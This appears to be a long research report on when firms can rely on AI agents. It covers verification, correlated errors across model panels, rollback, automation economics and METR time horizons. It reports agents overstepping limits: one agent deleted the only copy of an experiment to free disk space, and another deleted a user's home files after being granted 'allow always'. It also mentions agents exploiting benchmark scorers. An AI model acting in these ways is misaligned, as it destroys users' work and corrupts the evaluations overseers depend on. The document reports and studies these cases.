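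*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) shows how much retries could achieve with a perfect check. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, at least one attempt was correct for 98.9% of the tasks. That figure pools attempts from every system on the leaderboard, so it is weak evidence of what one agent could achieve by retrying. Ordinary AI judges can't pick out correct attempts well enough to reach 98.9%, partly because their scores, which tied in 27% of comparisons, are too coarse to separate good attempts from bad.

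Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to pick the best of several attempts. This raised success on Terminal-Bench from 81.8% to 90.2%, removing nearly half of the failures. The gains were smaller on software repairs, from 75.6% to 78.0%, and on biological data analysis, from 50.1% to 53.2%. Because the gain varies by task, a firm should measure it on its own tasks before relying on selection to reach the reliability it needs.

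### Voting and shared errors

Instead of checking one agent's output, a firm can run three agents and take the majority answer. If each is right with probability p and they err independently, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

At p = 0.9, the majority of three independent agents is right 97.2% of the time. Three agents cost $30 in the example, which moves the unchecked bar only slightly, to 96.2%, so they would meet it. If the three agents share every blind spot, they all fail together, and the majority is right only 90% of the time, the same as a single agent at a third of the price.

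Real models are closer to the second case than one might expect, given that different companies make them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs with known answers. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.56, where zero means no correlation and one means they always erred together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) collected three models' predictions of whether share prices would rise or fall.

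| Panel | Typical single model | Majority if errors were independent | Actual majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, three models | 92% | 98% | 93.3% |
| Kohli, nine models | 68% | about 94% | 72.0% |
| *Unanimously Bullish*, three models | 60% | 64.9% | 59.9% |

Kohli converts correlation into a number of effective votes. For n voters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

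n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With nine models and a correlation (ρ) of 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models can never raise that above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. People also disagree on some of those items, so not every "error" is a plain mistake. Share prices are also unusually hard to get right. But on the same 400 pairs, Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 among the three strong models and only 0.20 among five weaker ones, so better models don't seem to solve the problem.

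Adding weaker models can make a panel worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

The same thing happens when one agent repeats office work. Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 ten times on tasks from banking, law and consulting. When all ten attempts agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one had the right value in 74% of cases, but the most common value was right in only 47%. Disagreement was therefore a useful warning, but a value was not reliable just because all ten attempts agreed on it.

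They then had the same model check the claims against the source files. One part of the system settled disagreements, and another looked for evidence against claims that all ten attempts agreed on. Compared with a single attempt, the method raised average scores across five benchmarks by 6.4 points with Opus 4.8 and 6.2 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Majority voting gained only a little. A model with the same files but no procedure for using them got about half of the improvement available from choosing the best attempt. Checking the evidence again seems to help more than getting another answer, though running each task ten times is expensive.

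Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, advise against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they fail independently. The advice also applies to reviewers. Two independent checks that each catch 72% of mistakes would together catch 92%. If the eight security reviewers' errors were independent, their individual detection rates imply that together they should have missed fewer than one of the 265 flaws, but they missed 23.

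### Undoing mistakes

Undoing a mistake is another way to reduce L. Many agent products offer checkpoints, which save the state of a task so it can resume after a failure, and rollback, which undoes the agent's changes.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an agent's change exactly. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent or its user must be able to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A sent email fails the last condition even if the sender deletes it. Undoing a change can also do damage. In tests where a second person had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the saved copy erased that person's work.

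Waghmare and Sufi put 115 of 536 tools that agents can use (21.5%) in the least reversible class. Most of the 536 only read data, and among the 203 outside the safest class, the share was 57%. These labels are drafts. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample with AI assistance, the review agreed with only about half of the labels and rated most of the other tools as harder to undo. The percentages are also shares of available tools, while Anthropic's much lower figure of 0.8% was for actions that agents took.

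Users report that recovery features seldom restore an agent's run fully. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, searched for public accounts of these features in 38 agent products and found 128 cases of real use. The run recovered fully in 19 cases, partly in 54 and not at all in 45, with ten unclear. Rollback led to full recovery in one of 15 cases, and resuming from a checkpoint did so in one of 27. One user's undo command removed the agent's bad edit along with the user's own unsaved work. Logs of the agent's actions were more useful because they let people find and repair the damage themselves. Of the 25 cases involving logs, seven ended in full recovery and none in no recovery at all.

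These numbers can't be read as failure rates, because most of the cases come from complaints on GitHub, where users report problems and rarely mention an undo that worked. In controlled tests of agents that operate a screen, *PrecogUI* (2026) found that 70% to 73% of episodes resumed after the agent navigated back or restored a checkpoint, but those tests left out irreversible actions. The recovery rate in everyday use probably lies between what the complaints suggest and what the tests found, but little research exists to narrow it down. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found rollback in 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, and none measured how often recovery succeeded.

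Some of the difficulty is ordinary engineering. Ang and colleagues tested five database systems on workloads in which agents try many changes on separate copies of the data, and none completed the test. Their prototype saves a file system in 66 milliseconds, while a standard container took 11 seconds for two gigabytes, so frequent checkpoints may soon take little time. Outside services are a harder problem, since a firm can't restore a bank's or a customer's records from its own backup. When a firm can't undo an action, it can sometimes compensate for it, for example by cancelling an order and paying the fee. Hapuarachchi found research prototypes that do this, but no agent product that compensates for an agent's actions on outside systems.

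### Unseen errors and irreversible actions

Checking still leaves an average loss of (1 − p)(1 − d)L per task. Adding similar checks reduces this loss until the only errors left are ones that all the checks miss. Reducing it further requires a more reliable agent or a different kind of evidence, such as a test, a source document or a person who knows the project.

A check on the finished result can also miss harm done along the way. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent ran out of disk space while building a program and deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so weeks of computation were lost. The build succeeded and the benchmark scored the task as solved, and a better test of the program would not have caught the deletion.

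Such an action has to be stopped before it happens. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to test a rule that requires approval based on whether an action is reversible and whether the agent has already read outside data. The rule would have required approval before the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks where they could identify one, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. It would also have produced about 1.6 approval requests per harmless run. That is a small burden if someone considers each request properly, but people tend to become less attentive as requests pile up. One user in Hapuarachchi's collection chose "allow always" for a stuck software installation, and the agent then deleted files in the user's home folders. Withholding the permission would have prevented that, but an agent that isn't allowed to delete or send anything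 can't finish a job that requires it, such as filing a tax return.

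## Which steps do firms hand over when the steps depend on one another?

A firm that considers each step separately may hand over too few steps, or the wrong ones. Handing over a step gives people more time for the others, and it can remove the need to check the steps around it. Two economic models from 2026 each build on one of these effects. In both, a firm can benefit from giving an AI system a step that a person would do better.

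### Freed time improves the remaining tasks

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) keep Kremer's assumption that task qualities multiply together, but have one worker divide a fixed amount of time among the tasks. When a machine takes over a task, the worker spends the freed time on the remaining tasks and does them better.

A simple illustration, which is not from the paper, shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a product needs four tasks, and the worker's quality on each is b times the share of time it gets. With equal shares, each task has a quality of b/4 and the product a quality of (b/4)⁴. If a machine of quality θ (theta) does one task, the worker has a third of the time for each of the other three, and the product's quality becomes θ(b/3)³. The machine improves the product if

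θ > (b/4)⁴ / (b/3)³ = 27b/256 ≈ 0.105b

The other three tasks each improve by a third, which together multiplies the product's quality by about 2.4. A machine can therefore be worth using even if it is less than half as good as the worker, who had reached 0.25b on the task it takes over.

| Tasks already automated | Worker's quality on each remaining task | Machine quality needed to automate one more |
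|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25b | 0.105b |
| 1 | 0.33b | 0.148b |
| 2 | 0.5b | 0.25b |
| 3 | b | b |

Only the last task handed over requires a machine as good as the worker, because no other tasks remain to benefit from the worker's freed time. The reliability bar for a single task did not include this benefit to other tasks, because it was based only on the cost of the worker's time.

The size of the effect depends on how much the work improves with extra time. If quality rose with the square root of time, the first machine would have to be 65% as good as the worker instead of 42%. A bookkeeper who already gets 99% of entries right has little to gain from extra time, so freeing that time barely reduces how good the machine must be.

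The worker must also be able to move time between tasks. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) treats this flexibility as a matter of degree and notes that most models assume workers can shift effort freely. In the illustration, if the worker couldn't shift any time, the other tasks would stay unchanged and the first machine would have to reach 0.25b.

Workers may also spend the freed time on tasks they enjoy. In *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, Gans studies O-ring jobs in which a firm pays for a minimum amount of time on each task but can't stop workers from adding more. The firm then has an extra reason to automate an enjoyable task, because automating it keeps workers from spending too long on it.

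### Bundles, pay and exposure indices

Gans and Goldfarb derive three results from this mechanism. First, comparing human and machine task by task is not enough to decide which tasks to automate, as the 0.105b threshold shows. Second, firms may need to automate several tasks together, even when machine quality improves smoothly. Third, labour income can rise when automation is partial.

If the machines in the illustration have a price, a firm may need to automate a bundle of steps for automation to be profitable. Let b equal 1, let a perfect product be worth $100,000, and let each machine cost $2,000 per product. Without machines, the product is worth $391. One machine of quality 0.5 raises its value to $1,852, a gain of $1,461, which is less than the machine costs. Three such machines raise its value to $12,500, a gain of $12,109 for a cost of $6,000.

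The firm's best choice jumps from no machines to three when machine quality reaches about 0.40. A manager who considered only one machine at a time would buy none until quality reached 0.65. So a firm that sees no profit from using an agent on one step might still profit from using agents on several.

Labour income can rise in the same example. With three machines of quality 0.5, the firm has $6,500 left after paying for them, compared with $391 before. The product's value now depends entirely on how well the worker does the last task, so the worker is in a good position to ask for more. How much of the $6,500 goes to wages depends on bargaining and on how many other people could do that task. Even if the worker received all of it, labour's share would fall from 100% to 52% while its income rose.

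These results matter for forecasts of job losses. An exposure index scores each task in an occupation by whether AI could do it or greatly speed it up, and usually adds up the scores. Gans and Goldfarb argue that such linear formulas overstate displacement when tasks are complements, and that forecasters should instead identify bottlenecks and examine how automation changes the time workers spend on them. In the illustration, the firm needs the worker more than before, even though a machine does 75% of the tasks.

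The argument is convincing for occupations where customers will pay for better work. If they won't, a firm can use the freed time to employ fewer people, and an index may not overstate displacement at all.

### One check for several steps

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) bases its model on the time people spend checking AI output. In the model, a firm must complete a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or instruct an AI system and check the result. The firm can also let the AI do several consecutive steps and have a person check only the last one, which the paper calls an AI chain.

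If t is the time a person needs to instruct the AI and check one attempt, and q₁ to qₙ are the AI's success rates on the steps, the expected human time for a chain is

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

The denominator is Kremer's product again. The AI must get every step right, and the person sends the whole chain back until it does.

If a task has three equal steps, each with a probability q of success and a 10-minute check, checking every step separately takes an average of 30/q minutes, and checking only the end result takes 10/q³. Checking only the end is faster once q exceeds 0.58. It takes 13.7 minutes at q = 0.9, compared with 33.3 for separate checks, but 80 minutes at q = 0.5, compared with 60.

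Under this formula, the best chains are surprisingly long. With equal steps and equal checks, human time per step is lowest when a chain has about −1/ln(q) steps, where q is the success rate of each step. This gives nine or ten steps at a 90% success rate and about a hundred at 99%. At that length, the whole chain succeeds on only a little over a third of attempts. Long chains still minimise human time per step because, in this model, a person always notices a failure and the AI's own attempts add no cost.

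Letting an AI complete a long chain of steps before anyone checks its work is much less attractive when the check is imperfect. Suppose each check catches 90% of wrong outputs, the AI succeeds on 90% of steps, and the job has ten steps. If a person checks only the final output, 84% of accepted results are correct. If a person checks every step, about 90% are. Checking only at the end saves roughly 80 minutes, but if a wrong result costs $20,000, the additional errors cost an average of about $1,060 per accepted result. Chains therefore suit work where a mistake at any step shows up in the final output, such as a program with good tests.

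The model also assumes that checking a long chain takes no more time than checking its last step. Demirer and colleagues note that chains would still save time if each added step lengthened the check by less time than the step would take on its own.

### Why the AI gets steps that people do better

In one of the paper's examples, a person is better than the AI at two of three steps, but the cheapest arrangement is to give the AI all three. The table shows the paper's units of time as minutes.

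| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one attempt | AI success rate | Expected time with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Last | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step went to whoever is faster at it, the AI would do only the last one, and the total would be 35.4 minutes. Having the AI do all three in a chain takes 15.6 minutes. The chain succeeds only 26% of the time, but each attempt needs just one four-minute check, and it avoids the 25 minutes that the first step would otherwise take.

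The middle step goes to the AI because it lies between two steps worth combining. Combining only the middle and last steps would take 14.8 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes if done separately. If the AI's success rate on the middle step rose above about 43%, combining those two steps would save time even without the first.

The order of steps in a workflow therefore affects how much a firm gains from AI. In another of the paper's examples, a job has two steps that the AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds of step alternate, the firm does everything by hand in 28 minutes. If the two steps that the AI does fairly well are next to each other, a chain covers both and the total falls to 24.2 minutes. An exposure index would give both orderings the same score.

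An index that counts exposed steps could also leave out the hard middle step in the three-step example, because the AI fails at it most of the time. Chaining can therefore make the index too low or too high, whereas freed time is a reason to think it is too high.

### Why adoption jumps

Gradual improvement in AI can cause a sudden change in who does what. Demirer and colleagues show this with the middle and last steps of the earlier example. They assume that AI with a general quality level of α (alpha) has a success rate of α on the easy step and α¹¹ on the hard one.

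Below α = 0.5, a person does both steps. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, the AI does the easy step and a person checks it. Above about 0.92, the AI does both steps in a chain. Raising α by 0.01 saves about three seconds of human time just below this upper threshold but more than a minute just above it, because there a better AI succeeds more often on both steps.

This could explain why some firms report little benefit from a better AI model while others reorganise after the same release. It also makes past savings a poor guide to future ones. In the economic model, the assignment of work and the gain from further improvement jump, but human time falls continuously.

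Over a longer period, a firm can also change which steps belong to which job. In the model, a job's wage bill is the skill it requires multiplied by the time it takes, so a highly paid worker is expensive even while doing something easy. But passing work between people takes time, which favours broad jobs. A professor wipes the board, for example, because finding someone else to do it would take longer.

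AI reduces both the wages saved by splitting a job and the cost of handing work from one person to another. Suppose one task requires three units of skill for an hour, the next requires one unit for two hours, and handing over the work takes the first worker three more hours. If pay is proportional to skill, one person doing both tasks needs four units of skill for three hours, which costs 12. Two people cost 14, with 12 for the first and 2 for the second. If an AI does the first task and checking its work takes an hour and only half a unit of skill, one person costs 4.5 and two cost 4, so the firm splits a job it had kept together. With other numbers it would combine jobs, so the model doesn't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

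### Evidence from workflows

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions on two sets of workflows. One covers 872 occupations in O*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations into about 18,000 tasks. The other covers 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement and order management, documented by members of the American Productivity & Quality Center (APQC). They used Anthropic's classification of millions of conversations with Claude to identify the tasks people already do with AI. They measured a task's exposure to AI by human ratings of whether a language model could at least halve the time the task takes without loss of quality.

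| Prediction | O*NET occupations | APQC processes |
|---|---|---|
| AI-executed steps come in runs | Average run of 1.45 steps, longer than in random arrangements | Average run of 1.16 steps, also longer |
| A step is more likely to go to AI if its neighbour does | 11 percentage points more likely; 4 to 6 with controls | Too few comparable steps to test |
| AI does fewer steps where exposed steps are scattered | No clear effect | 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations fewer for each standard deviation of scatter |

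The first prediction was tested by comparing the actual runs with those in 1,000 random arrangements of steps within each workflow and another 1,000 that moved steps between related workflows. The actual runs were longer than chance would produce, but long runs were rare.

For the second, they compared 10,708 tasks across occupations, treating tasks with the same type of activity as instances of one step. The lower estimates, which control for the occupational group or the type of activity, are 4 to 6 points, a sizeable difference given that AI does only about 13% of all O*NET tasks. With those controls, AI use two steps away made almost no difference, which fits chaining well.

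To measure scatter, they counted how many separate tasks would remain if AI did every exposed step and each run of such steps became one chain. With m steps, of which e are exposed in r runs, their index is

1 − (e − r)/m

Five steps score 0.8 on the index when two exposed steps are adjacent, and 1 when no exposed steps are adjacent. The researchers held the share of exposed steps constant so that the index would measure how the exposed steps are arranged rather than how many there are.

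A serious weakness is that O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so the researchers asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put each occupation's tasks in the most reasonable order. If the model tended to place similar tasks together, and AI tends to be good at tasks that resemble each other, then AI-executed tasks would appear in runs even if nobody chained them. The results held up under ten other prompts, and the method recovered much of the order in workflows where the order was known, so a quirk of the prompt probably doesn't explain the results. But similar tasks can also be next to each other in the real order, so runs could still appear without chaining. The neighbour test depends entirely on this ordering and has no counterpart in the APQC data.

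The APQC evidence avoids the problem because practitioners supplied the order of the steps. But those steps had no AI labels, so the researchers gave each one the labels of the O*NET task with the most similar wording. Neighbouring steps with similar descriptions could match the same task and get the same label, which would also create runs. This matching marked only 4% of steps as AI-executed.

An earlier version of Demirer and colleagues' paper reported less AI use in occupations with scattered steps. In the October 2026 version, the effect for occupations is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and only the APQC data show less AI use where steps are scattered. Demirer and colleagues suggest that a measure of how steps are arranged works best where people recorded the order. That is plausible, but a result that appears in only one of two datasets is moderate evidence at best.

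None of these tests identifies a chain directly. The Claude data show that people used AI for two neighbouring tasks, but not whether a person checked the work between them. The researchers describe the results as associations because nobody assigned AI to steps at random.

### An older case

Dependence between tasks can also slow automation by making any change expensive. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company of the twentieth century, took decades to replace its operators, who connected calls by hand, with mechanical switches. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute much of the delay to the many other parts of the business that interacted with the operators' work. They call such work an "integral task". Even after AT&T had adapted its system, mechanical switches were profitable only in larger markets, so they spread as the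 technology improved or service areas grew.

Market size matters because much of the cost of reorganising is the same however much work the machine then does. If a firm must spend $100,000 on new procedures before an agent can take over a task, and the agent saves $190 each time, the firm must do the task more than 526 times to recover the cost. A small firm may sensibly wait even if the agent is as reliable as its staff. Demirer and colleagues leave out this kind of cost by holding the set of steps fixed.

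The comparison with AI agents is loose because AT&T had to install physical equipment, while an agent can often use the software employees already use. Many firms could therefore adapt faster than AT&T did, but probably not when the step they hand over supplies information to every other department.

### Telling the two theories apart

Freed time and chaining both make the value of automating one step depend on the others, and both can make adoption jump. They differ in which steps people keep. In the illustration of freed time, each machine makes the next one harder to justify on quality alone, because the worker gets better at the remaining tasks. The threshold rises from 0.105b to b, and people keep the tasks where their full attention helps most. Under chaining, a human step between two AI steps adds another check, so the firm may hand that step to the AI even if a person does it much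 better.

The order of tasks matters only under chaining. A worker who saves an hour can spend it on any task in the job, not only the next one. The O*NET result that only immediately neighbouring tasks matter therefore favours chaining, although it depends on the order in which a language model placed the tasks.

A firm could get better evidence by giving an agent one step in randomly chosen teams and recording what happens to the other steps. If freed time is the main effect, the firm should see people spend longer on the remaining steps and make fewer mistakes in them, even in distant ones. If chaining is the main effect, it should see teams hand over adjacent steps next and check less often, with little change in the quality of distant steps. The firm could also reorder a workflow without changing the steps themselves. That should change which steps the AI does only if chaining matters.

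Both effects could well operate in the same office, and their relative strength probably varies with how much of the day people spend checking. In lecture slides from March, Autor (2026) wrote of AI and organisational change that "we know almost nothing about this so far", because research had concentrated on individual workers. Agents may make the question easier to study, since their logs can record which steps they carried out and where a person intervened.

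## How reliable are agents on long tasks?

In the worked example, unchecked delegation was worthwhile only if the agent's success rate was above a threshold, which ranged from 78% to 98% depending on how serious a mistake would be. Current agents often fall short of that on tasks that take a person several hours. The shortfall depends on the kind of task and on whether success is measured on a benchmark or in everyday work.

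### How METR measures a time horizon

Claims about agents' performance on long tasks usually come from METR's benchmark. It gives each agent a time horizon, which is the length of task at which the agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the four-step method.

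1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.
2. The agent attempts each task six times, within a limit on time and on the amount of text it processes. Reviewers then look for runs in which it got credit by exploiting the scoring program.
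3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/H)^β]

Here t is the time the task takes a human, H is the 50% horizon, and β (beta) sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is H divided by 4^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These estimates imply a β of about 0.59, so doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure (the ratio of failures to successes) by about half.

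A time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A 50% horizon describes the average success rate across tasks of that length, so an agent may always succeed at some of them and always fail at others.

METR also counts only coherent pieces of work, so it treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. This makes sense for measuring difficulty, but it leaves out a common kind of weak-link job. If a firm needs a thousand easy records to all be correct, an agent that gets 99% of records right will almost never deliver a clean set, however long its time horizon.

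### Results up to November 2026

The best 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results from November 2026, in which public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

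The figures for single models are much less certain than the trend. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says the benchmark had few very long tasks and METR often had to guess how long those would take a person. When METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, the number lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. In May it still warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longer tasks added in November were meant to deal with this.

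For delegation, the 80% horizon is more useful than the 50% one, but METR measures it less well. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. A METR researcher points out that an agent that improves on the tasks it usually fails can end up with a lower 80% horizon. This may partly explain why Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% but did no better than older models at 80%.

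Horizon estimates also depend on which curve is fitted. METR (2026) found in March that other reasonable curves would reduce the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The logistic curve is very sensitive to mistakes on very easy tasks, which tend to make it too flat.

After Opus 4.5, METR's best 80% horizon rose to 1 hour 10 minutes during 2026. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons stayed what it was for Opus 4.5, a rough estimate for a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours is an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours. That estimate rises to five hours if the logistic curve understates the 80% horizon by half.

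The same curve gives a rough estimate of how long agents might take to reach the bars in the worked example. If β stays the same, each doubling of the horizon cuts the odds of failure on a task of fixed length by a third. An agent that succeeds on 80% of such tasks then needs about four and a half more doublings to reach 96.1%, the bar when a mistake costs $20,000. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 16 months, and reaching 98% would take about 22. So even if progress continues at its recent pace, a task that agents can do most of the time today may still be unsuitable to delegate without checks next year.

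Agents are weaker at work that needs judgement and gives no quick feedback. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These results are hard to reconcile unless METR's bar is lower than being useful to its own staff, but either way models are improving at this work from a low level.

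Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model substantially better than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, at verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that it could fully automate AI research and development.

Several features of the benchmark affect how far its results carry over to a firm:

- The people METR timed were new to each task, like a freelancer or a recent hire. An experienced employee who knows the project would often finish sooner, so a "two-hour" task in the benchmark may be less than two hours of that employee's work.
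- METR leaves out attempts in which the human failed. Including them would make the tasks longer, and the horizons with them.
- A program scores the tasks. In follow-up work METR found that agents did substantially worse when it assessed the whole of their output, and its original paper found lower success on messier tasks.
- Horizons differ widely between fields. METR's researcher put them 40 to 100 times lower for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software, as of January 2026.

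For some work, a task's length may not predict whether an agent succeeds. SWE-Lancer is a set of paid freelance coding jobs, and a job's price should roughly follow the hours it takes. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and how often a model succeeded at it.

### Why there is no 99% horizon

METR doesn't report a horizon at 99% success, although that would be the most relevant number for strict weak-link work. Extending Opus 4.5's curve to 99% gives a task length of about seven seconds, but that isn't a credible estimate for the model because it extrapolates far beyond the tasks that determine the curve's shape.

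Measuring 99% directly takes many trials, for a reason that applies equally to a firm testing an agent on its own work. An agent with failure rate f gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a perfect record satisfies

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms, n × ln(1 − f) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so

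f ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, which matches the METR researcher's estimate for each band of task length.

METR's enlarged set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. A model that solved all of them could still have a failure rate of nearly 10% on such tasks. Running each task six times gives 186 results, but they aren't independent trials, because we learn little from repeating a task about the kinds of task the benchmark leaves out.

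Some of the benchmark's tasks may also be broken or unfair. If 2% of them are impossible, no model can score above 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon at zero. Measuring a 99% horizon would also require very short tasks, since agents don't yet reach 99% on long ones, and short tasks are harder to design and time.

A perfect record is hard to achieve even for an agent that meets the bar. For each bar in the worked example, the table shows how many trials without a failure would give 95% confidence that an agent meets it, and how often a 99% reliable agent would complete that many without failing.

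| Loss from a wrong output | Bar | Trials needed, with no failures | Chance that a 99% reliable agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 78% | 13 | 88% |
| $1,000 | 87.5% | 23 | 79% |
| $20,000 | 96.1% | 76 | 47% |
| $50,000 | 98.1% | 153 | 21% |

At a loss of $20,000, a firm that required a perfect record in 76 trials would turn away a good agent more than half the time. It could allow one failure, but the upper limit on the agent's failure rate would then be about 4.7/n for n trials, so the firm would need about 120 trials.

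A firm has an advantage over METR because it only needs to know how well the agent does the firm's own job. It can test the agent on a few hundred old invoices or support tickets whose correct outcome it already knows, for little more than the agent's price. The result holds only as long as new cases resemble the old ones and the agent stays the same. If the supplier replaces the model every few months, the firm has to repeat the test each time, and a task that comes up twenty times a year never provides enough cases.

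### Success rates inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which appeared on 18 November, estimates how often agents succeed at research tasks delegated by the company's staff. The first two rows of the table show the success rates without human intervention, as reported by The Rundown AI. The last two rows, which are not OpenAI's, come from drawing the type of curve METR uses through the two success rates for each month, with each rate placed at the middle of its time band on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

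| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

Both success rates rose sharply, but the implied 80% horizon barely moved because the odds of success improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow the same trend as the 50% and 80% horizons. OpenAI's numbers give only weak reason to doubt this for real work, because the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data. Changing October's 35% by two percentage points in either direction would put that month's 80% horizon anywhere from 10 to 24 minutes.

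OpenAI's mix of tasks also changed over the period. Researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate, making the agents' improvement look larger than it was. They may equally have started giving agents harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement.

Even in October, an agent working alone failed on more than half of the tasks in both bands. Success rates vary widely between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, in which a new model learns from data, but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. In the worked example, a 79% success rate would be just high enough for an agent whose mistakes do no harm beyond the lost output. The coding tasks would need a check, a human to step in, or failures that do very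 little harm.

OpenAI's researchers use agents anyway. The Rundown AI reports that median use in October was $2,400 per researcher per day at list prices, and in a survey of 101 people the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. This is understandable because in research, a failed experiment or a broken script often wastes only the attempt, and the person who delegated it can usually tell that it failed. The survey respondents also complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", so some failures do waste their time.

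The amount of human help also matters, because only unassisted successes count when deciding whether to delegate work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post with the same main title, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The post also reported that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed an intervention. A system can therefore do some tasks that would take a person days and still be unable to finish most half-day tasks alone.

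### Naam's case against the benchmarks

Benchmarks may be a poor guide to what agents can do in practice if the best models METR has tested have a 50% horizon of 27 hours, while OpenAI's agents have one of about two hours on the company's own work. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks are badly misleading and that forecasts which extrapolate from them are worse.

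Naam compares 80% time horizons. METR had not measured all of the relevant models, so he converts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, into a METR time horizon. For matching models, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's, which come from its model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The horizons assumed in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, are more than 110 times as long as those in either company's internal data.

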